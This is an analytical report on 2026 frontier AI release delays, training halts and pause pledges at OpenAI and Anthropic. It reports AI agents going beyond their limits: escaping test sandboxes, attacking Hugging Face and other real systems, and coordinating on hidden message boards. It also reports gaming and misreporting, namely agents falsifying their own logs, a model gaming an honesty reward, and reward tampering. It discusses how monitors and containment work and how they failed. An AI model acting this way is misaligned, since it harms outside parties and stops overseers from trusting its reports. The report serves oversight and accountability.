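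UK AISI had good reason to use a simulation. It reported that in late July, agents in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Most of these cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. A closed simulation prevents such accidents but gives the model more chances to notice that something is artificial.

UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. It found that Astra carried out these unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra's rate is more than twice the one in the system card, perhaps because the test conditions differed.

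OpenAI's most similar test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that the test covered only two planted services and was limited evidence about other situations. Neither result settles which model is better behaved, but together they make OpenAI's general claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol seem less certain than it did at launch.

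The system card included the UK result for Astra but no figure for Sol on the same test, so customers could not see that an outside evaluation ranked the models differently. It is unclear whether UK AISI had tested Sol by then. OpenAI knew before the launch that an outside evaluator had seen Astra attack targets beyond its task, but there is no sign that this delayed the release. The finding may have contributed to the safeguards, since the new monitoring system is meant to catch unauthorised actions of this kind.

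### Causes in the other three cases

The table separates four possible causes for each launch. "Not shown" means that a cause is possible but the available evidence does not link it to the date.

| Model | What happened | Outside finding | Company's own threshold or tests | Government pressure | Commercial or technical reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed by several weeks at most, then released in stages from 3 September | Not shown | Main cause | Not shown | Engineering work, largely to meet the threshold |
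| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release shelved | Not shown | Main reported cause | Not shown | May have made the decision easier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Released in July after METR's June assessment | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unavailable for roughly 18 days after launch | Not shown | Not shown | Most likely, on thin evidence | Not shown |

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. It is unclear whether a written threshold required this decision or management used its discretion.

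UK AISI had found a similar fault in the first Astra, and OpenAI released that model. The contrast is imperfect evidence that OpenAI acts on its own findings and ignores other people's. The internal tests may have revealed something worse. OpenAI had also suffered another security incident in September, and shelving an update less than a month after a major launch was probably easier than shelving the launch itself. UK AISI's work may also have influenced what OpenAI tested for. Still, the reported reason for shelving the update was an internal result.

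METR assessed **GPT-5.6 Sol** in June and OpenAI released it in July, so the assessment came early enough to affect the release date. There is no evidence that it did, and it is unclear whether the date moved at all. OpenAI may just have needed the time between the two to prepare the product. METR did not consider the time-horizon figures it published in June robust, so they would have been a weak basis for demanding a delay.

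Some of the worst findings about Sol came after its release. Two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July incident involved Sol with its cyber filters disabled. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI developed a test in which Sol attacked a planted target more than half the time. These results came too late to affect Sol's release date, but they gave OpenAI and UK AISI better tests for Astra. Apollo's access also improved, since it could read Astra's chain of thought but not Sol's.

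Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump's executive order on early government access. The model then became unavailable for roughly 18 days. This happened after the launch, so it cannot be explained by a tester needing more time before release.

Government pressure is the most plausible cause of the suspension. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* describes the government's role in June as pulling plugs, and quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying on 1 September that Anthropic had "done what we asked". These remarks suggest that officials had intervened and that Anthropic had cooperated, but they do not establish that officials ordered this suspension or, if they did, why. The executive order ruled out compulsory licensing, so officials would presumably have needed another legal power or Anthropic's agreement.

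Government pressure could also result from an outside finding. If tests by CAISI, part of Lutnick's department, found a fault that led officials to act, Fable 5 would be a case of a model taken off the market because of an outside evaluation. If officials acted for some other reason, the suspension would show only that the government can interrupt a release, which is no evidence about the access pledges. The remarks by Lutnick and the blog do not establish why officials acted.

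## Training halted after incidents, July to September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their models attacked computer systems outside the tests they were taking. These halts are good evidence that a frontier company will interrupt training for safety reasons after a serious failure. They are much weaker evidence that outside evaluators can make a company stop, because each company decided for itself when to stop and restart.

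| Halt | What stopped | What kept running | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early July | A number of evaluations | Not stated | About two days, until 7 July |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Customer products and some other research | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Start date not given; probably under six weeks |
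| Anthropic, summer | Outsiders' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Anthropic's own tests, after a brief pause | Over by 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Apparently other RL tasks | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI, late September | Work with tools on its most capable models, and perhaps all their training | Possibly work without tools | End date unclear |

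### The restart that came too early

OpenAI's first halt of the summer came before the attack on Hugging Face. In late June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took control of Artifactory, an internal server meant to let them install software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation. According to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

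The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it. Redwood Research reports that the company paused some evaluations during the investigation and approved a restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI had removed a shared credential and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. On 8 July agents found a new way to leave each other messages on the server and a new route to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

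OpenAI had repaired the holes the agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for others. An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The restart therefore depended on too narrow a question. An outside evaluator might not have asked a better one, but an outsider who had seen the May and June reports together would have had reason to.

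### Two weeks without deployment-focused RL

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It locked away the research model behind most of the attack. It also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability. The pause seems to have ended before the public heard of it, so outsiders had no chance to check it while it lasted. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale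 training, other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

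This is a considerable improvement on June, when the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. A run should now stop unless somebody can justify continuing. But OpenAI's staff still judge whether an alarm is false, often under pressure to keep an expensive run going. Under a similar arrangement at Anthropic, reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for too long.

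The new monitoring also uses compute, roughly 20 per cent as much as the inference it monitors, by OpenAI's estimate (inference is running a model, as opposed to adjusting it). At that rate, a company with 1,000 chips for running its models on training tasks and monitoring them would have about 833 for the tasks and 167 for the monitoring, so it would get about a sixth less done with the same chips. This is one of the few burdens that OpenAI has quantified, though a company can make up the loss by buying more chips. The estimate does not cover pretraining.

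Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing is less about a fixed delay than about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Two weeks might be more than enough by that test, or far too little, but OpenAI itself set the standards and judged whether it had met them.

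### The hold on the largest run

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It announced on 1 September that it had restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

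OpenAI did not say when the hold began. If it was a response to the attack, it can hardly have begun before 20 July, so it lasted at most about five and a half weeks. It is also unclear whether the run had already started, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. Stopping a run halfway is a harder decision than delaying one, since the company has already used compute on it and has staff waiting for the result.

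OpenAI says the security work caused significant cost and delays to frontier research. This is plausible because engineers had to move each workload into a safer environment. OpenAI gave no figure for the delay or the unused compute, so the hold is good evidence that a run was delayed but poor evidence that total compute fell.

### Six days on the premises

The main outside check on OpenAI that summer was an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for it. The two sides agreed its terms on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, bringing the total to six days. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

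METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 complete records of what agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

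They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents had already worked out the answers by other means, but believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

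The agents also developed ways to falsify their own records. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained faked results, all apparently small experiments. This is a serious problem for supervising training by reading logs, because a model that can break out of its environment may also be able to edit the evidence. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

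OpenAI controlled the scope and much of the publication. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also left out three questions that matter for a restart:

- how the behaviour had arisen during training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- whether its planned repairs were adequate

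OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and removed some context on how the main model was trained. According to METR, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions. That is a good reason to want investigators whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

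The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to have a larger role after the next serious incident. They would lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse the training data. With that access, they could start to answer the question about training that the July terms excluded.

### The report and the restart

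METR published its report on 26 August, two days before OpenAI restarted the large run. OpenAI did not link the two, and its account of the restart mentions only the new safety and security requirements.

The report's publication date is a poor guide to METR's influence, because OpenAI had seen earlier versions. The investigators had written a first version and raised questions about the data before their second visit on 5 August. OpenAI says their assessment informed its own analysis of the incident. Their findings could have shaped the requirements for the restart, or OpenAI could have arrived at those requirements independently.

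However, the report could not have served as approval for the restart, because METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's repairs and had not seen the company's own incident report before publication. METR's November contract to study OpenAI's largest RL run is much more relevant to whether outside access limits training, although it too gave METR no say over whether a run continues.

### Anthropic stops its outside testers

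Anthropic's halts followed the discovery that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company reported three such incidents on 30 July, all in an outside evaluator's environment that had internet access by mistake. UK AISI reported another on 4 August, from a test in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. During the pause, it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test before the model can carry them out, and moved its high-risk internal tests into better-isolated environments. Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by the time of the post, which gives no exact dates.

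The first of these halts reduced outside access. A company that stops its evaluators' work after an accident may be acting quite responsibly, but for as long as the halt lasts it also knows less about what its unreleased models can do, and so do the evaluators. Anthropic then asked the outside testers to commit to a set of practices, including:

- no internet access by default
- a check that each task can be solved
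- explicit limits in the model's instructions
- continuous monitoring that ends a run when the model goes out of bounds

These rules are sensible, particularly the one about solvable tasks, given what happened at OpenAI with impossible ones. They also mean that the conditions for resuming work in this case applied to the evaluators as well as the company.

The pause in training was narrower. RL takes place in environments, each combining a task, the tools a model may use and a rule for scoring the result. Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments for its unreleased models for several weeks and added monitoring to them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most RL had resumed by 1 September. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an improved classifier.

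Anthropic had a good technical reason to concentrate on training environments. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. If a small set of flawed environments can do that much harm, removing them may be more useful than stopping all training for a month.

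Anthropic had also interrupted training before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, because the model had begun to write notes to an imagined reviewer and to game a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. The freeze may not have stopped training, and Anthropic does not say in its post that it did. Anthropic attributes both decisions to problems it found itself, so they are evidence that internal monitoring can affect a run.

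Outsiders could not verify how much reinforcement learning had stopped, or whether the restarted environments were safe. Anthropic planned for METR to review the incidents, but not the pause. In the same post, it distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from coordinated pacing across the industry, and said coordinated pacing should be verifiable. A company's own decisions also need verification if the public is to rely on them.

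### The wider pause in late September

OpenAI stopped training again less than a month after restarting the large run. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, so the trigger is not entirely clear.

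The scope is also unclear. If "with tool-use" applies to everything in the phrase, pretraining could have continued, because a model does not use tools while learning from text. If it applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all other training of its most capable models. The press interpreted the announcement as a pause in training the latest models. Pretraining usually uses the most compute, so the size of any slowdown depends heavily on which reading is correct.

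OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the company. It is unclear when the pause ended or what evidence led OpenAI to end it. OpenAI later described alignment tests of its GPT-6.2 models, which suggests that training resumed, though much of the work on those models could have been done before the pause.

OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its network isolation before the August restart, and an agent still got through. But this time OpenAI stopped the run, whereas in June its staff had let the evaluation continue.

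### A safety case before training continues

In September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing a frontier RL run. This requirement would apply during training, whereas most earlier rules applied to release. It would also replace a vague condition for restarting, such as confidence in the safeguards, with an argument that other people could examine.

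The Hugging Face attack suggests some of what such a safety case would need to show. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that training had rewarded attempts to search for hidden files and probe network settings, which became more common as the run went on. In a serious safety case, the developer would have to identify a trend like that and explain why it was safe to continue. It would also need evidence that the monitors would catch an escape and that the agents had not tampered with the records. Apollo's four claims about subversion address many of the same requirements.

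OpenAI had started to build one of the parts in August. In its technical report, it promises thresholds for misbehaviour during RL that would separate problems needing immediate containment from those it can fix during the run or before the next one. These thresholds would make a safety case harder to skew if OpenAI publishes them and sets them before it sees the results.

Tests alone may not be enough to support a safety case, since a developer could write a persuasive one from clean results and still be wrong. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

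OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee both helped review its response to the attack. Those arrangements do not let an outside evaluator reject a safety case. Unless OpenAI changes them, the run could continue even if METR or Apollo found a flaw in the safety case and published as much of that finding as the redactions allowed.

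## Promises to slow down: Anthropic's pause clause and its delayed training run

The halts of summer 2026 were responses to accidents, but a company can also promise in advance to slow down if its safety work falls behind. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and withdrew most of it in February 2026. In November it announced that it had postponed its next large training run, though apparently no published rule required it to.

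### The pause clause of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much catastrophic harm they could do, an idea taken from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own requirements for securing a model against theft and deploying it safely. The policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build larger models before it could meet those requirements.

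The clause would, for example, have required Anthropic to stop training larger models if tests during training showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and the company had not finished the protections against theft required at the corresponding level. The pause would have lasted until those protections were ready, however long that took and whatever Anthropic's competitors were doing. The clause restricted training as well as release, and it was stricter than anything the companies had promised the White House two months earlier.

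Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy with its board's approval. The 2023 version also envisaged loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

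There is no public record of Anthropic stopping a training run under the clause. Its safeguards may always have been adequate for its models, or it may have judged those safeguards generously.

### What version 3.0 took out

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The duty to pause, which in 2023 had depended on Anthropic's own safeguards, now also depended on its lead over competitors.

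Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Staff who defended the change said political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of their hopes. They had expected company policies to become a model for regulation, and a pause clause makes more sense if every developer will eventually have to follow it. They also thought the old policy put staff under pressure to conclude that a model was not dangerous, because declaring it dangerous could trigger requirements that Anthropic could not meet.

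The new policy weakens the old clause's promise to stop and relies mainly on disclosure instead, which gives outsiders more to examine. Anthropic publishes risk reports and safety roadmaps, describes the protections it thinks the whole industry needs, and invites outsiders to criticise its reasoning. METR's reviews of the August risk report resulted from this approach.

Critics in the AI safety community replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Some recalled employees comparing the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, and said that people had made career decisions based on it. They argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its competitors did, it could have written that in 2023. Others pointed out that the company's leaders stood to become extremely rich if it kept growing, and that if Anthropic lamented the lack of political will, it could help create some by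 saying publicly that a pause is desirable.

The defenders answered, much as Karnofsky had in 2024, that such policies have to change as companies learn, and that early writing on them had openly discussed escape clauses. Their point about escape clauses is fair, since anyone who read the 2024 version closely would have been warned. But moving a threshold as the science improves is different from removing the consequence of crossing it, and many people had supported the policy because of that consequence.

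### Clauses that depend on a competitor

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, on four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

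These conditions make the clause considerably better than unrestricted permission, particularly the public announcement, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI would judge whether it had met the other three. With Astra, it tightened its safeguards instead, which caused some delay.

If a company has to pause only while it has a significant lead, the pause can last only about as long as the lead. For example, a company that is four months ahead might find its safeguards inadequate and stop training while its nearest competitor carries on. After three months the competitor would have almost caught up, so the lead would no longer be significant and the first company could resume, whether or not it had fixed the safeguards. Amodei says the gap between American frontier companies is rarely more than a few months. If fixing the safeguards takes a year,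 the clause does not require a pause that long. The 2023 version would have, but the company would have lost its place in the race, which Anthropic did not want to give up.

In June 2026 Anthropic made another pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival would always refuse. That may be too cynical, since the offer could help to start negotiations, but the pledge did not by itself slow Anthropic down.

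Amodei also promises to stop altogether in the November essay. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't mention competitors in this promise, but he also doesn't describe the evidence that would change Anthropic's mind. thezvi saw no explanation of why Amodei expects he would notice such a problem and act on it.

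### A later start for the next Claude

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which appeared on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that these models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying that Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress".

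Anthropic's delay is the only one of the halts and delays of 2026 that clearly affects pretraining. OpenAI's summer pauses concerned reinforcement learning and evaluations, and the scope of its September pause is disputed. Anthropic also acted before anything had gone wrong with the model, as advocates of pause clauses had always wanted companies to do.

Amodei announced three other measures alongside the delay.

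| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The main training run of its next model | Smaller-scale research | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Hold on general release | New frontier models | Sales of models already released | When Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable | Safety, security and alignment work with that model | 14 days after training |
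| Staff transfers | Capabilities work by dozens of technical employees, with more than 100 others to follow | The remaining capabilities teams | No date announced |

The hold on releases received its own news coverage, including CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The hold's practical effect is hard to judge. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers already had new models when the hold became public. The word "general" also seems to allow Anthropic to give a model to selected customers.

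The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which models do. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which is often debatable. If an engineer uses the new model in its first week to speed up code that both the alignment and pretraining teams run, that work could be classified either way. Anthropic's voluntary wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require.

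The staff transfers may be the biggest sacrifice among these measures. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first few dozen people came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that the next group of more than 100 includes senior technical leaders. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post cited these moves as evidence that Anthropic was doing more than shifting a date. That seems right, because Anthropic can spare time more easily than experienced researchers. But Anthropic did not say how large its capabilities teams are or whether it will hire replacements.

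Most of the work during the six weeks is meant to prevent theft. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but it gives no breakdown by severity, so the issues could all be trivial or include a few very serious ones. On alignment, Mathur lists improvements to reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. Before using a major algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic will also assess how it affects safety and how easily people can monitor the resulting model.

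None of this binds Anthropic for long. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He calls them "first steps" that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Under the January condition, pretraining for the next run should not begin until Anthropic is satisfied, but nobody outside the company knows what would satisfy it. Anthropic could also drop this condition more easily than it dropped the pause clause, because it would not need to change a written policy.

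### Could anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be about to spend the time and compute on post-training them, which it would have done anyway. Anthropic would then be presenting a normal part of its production cycle as a delay.

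The best evidence against this suspicion is in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. According to Tech Trenches, the risk section of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, already disclosed that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even this hostile blog accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. Another of StanislavKrym's commenters argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Both arguments make an invented delay unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence of how long the delay was, because a planned start date can be vague. If the internal schedule was "November if the clusters are ready", for example, Anthropic could describe an ordinary slip as a deliberate delay.

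METR's embedded team at Anthropic could in principle determine whether the company slowed down. It could compare the run's original schedule with the new one, confirm that no early version of the run had started, and check whether researchers kept new models out of capabilities work for 14 days. This would be the first time employee-like access verified a slowdown, which is how Amodei proposed using it in September. There is no sign that METR has done this or that Anthropic has asked it to.

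The evaluators probably did not prompt the delay either. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, which would be a good reason to slow down. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story that covers both the estimate and the delay, does not connect them, and Amodei credits the company's own decision to raise its standards. The dates also count against a connection, because the estimate became public only weeks before the essay, probably in METR's review of 5 November, and the prospectus puts the decision in October at the latest. METR's staff could have shared their findings with Anthropic before publishing them, though nobody has claimed that they did.

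The evaluators could not enforce the delay either. If Anthropic began pretraining in December, or in January with the security work unfinished, METR could only say so publicly.

### What six weeks are worth

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are only a few months apart. One way to test that claim is to measure how much the best models normally improve in six weeks.

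Anthropic estimated in June that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. By simple arithmetic, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.27 in six weeks at that pace (2 to the power of 42/122, counting four months as about 122 days). If a model could complete a 10-hour task, one released six weeks later could complete a task of about 12 hours and 40 minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the index's recent growth at about 15 points a year, which works out to about 1.7 points in six weeks (15 × 42/365).

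Those figures describe six weeks without any progress, so they are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what Anthropic gave up. A training run depends on a long series of smaller, cheaper experiments with data, designs and training methods. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that this smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

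As an invented example, suppose Anthropic plans to start a 90-day run in mid-November but starts it 42 days late. During the delay, its researchers find a method that reaches the same result with a fifth less computation. On the same chips, the run now takes 72 days and finishes 24 days late. If they find nothing, it finishes 42 days late. The company could also use the saved computation to train a better model and accept the later date. Post-training can also improve existing models during the delay.

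Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much lower figure for the effect on risk. Lifland works at Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might automate its own development. In the group's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research and development continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

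This need not contradict Amodei. The next Claude could well arrive several weeks late with little effect on the date at which AI becomes dangerous, since that date depends on years of accumulated research at several companies. The estimate of two to three days still calls for caution, more about its size than its direction, because it comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions. The group also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so it has reason to find a voluntary delay inadequate.

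In the same model, the less conspicuous 14-day wait has a larger effect, because it recurs with every generation of models and each late generation also holds up the next, whereas a single late run causes only one delay. If Anthropic applied the wait to each new model throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. Nearly all white-collar work would be automated about four weeks later than otherwise. These delays depend on Anthropic keeping up what it calls an experiment for years.

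### Competitors and investors

Anthropic's competitors did not wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when it released Gemini 4 Neon and said it ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI responded to the essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News.

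If its competitors keep their pace, Anthropic could lose up to six weeks relative to them, or nearly half of a three-month lead. It had accepted a longer delay before. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. Anthropic could learn from the finished model during that release delay, but a delay in pretraining leaves it without a finished model to learn from.

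Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares fell below their $83 issue price the following week. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the shares closed up 15.9 per cent at $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to ABC News. The rise does not show that they approved of it, however, because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced many funds to buy the shares regardless of Amodei's plans. And if the prospectus had disclosed the delay in October, investors who read it already knew about it when they bought their first shares.

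## Compute spending before and after the pledges

None of the published access pledges limits how much compute a company may buy or use. Spending plans grew quickly throughout 2026. OpenAI's reported projections rose in July and again in September, and by November Anthropic had commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. This growth is weak evidence about the effect of the September pledges, because the companies had planned much of the spending before making them. But Anthropic's contracts make a voluntary cut less likely, since it owes much of the money whether or not it uses the chips.

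### Caps on compute, text by text

The table covers three things a pledge could cap: a company's total number of chips, the compute it uses for training, and the share of its compute that goes to capabilities work (research meant to make models more powerful).

| Text | Any cap on compute? | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | None |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | No | None |
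| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | A company must stop developing a model if it judges the risk intolerable, but can use the chips for another |
| US testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | None announced | None announced |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | Unknown, because the text is secret | Up to 30 days of government access before release |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Audits of controls that operate during training |
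| Anthropic's evaluator pledge, September 2026 | No | Amodei proposed industry-wide limits on the rate of progress but did not commit to any |
| OpenAI's matching pledge and November contracts | None announced | METR examines the largest RL run but cannot limit its size |

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute itself in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

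Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Those people disagreed about whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year, adding up to 20.

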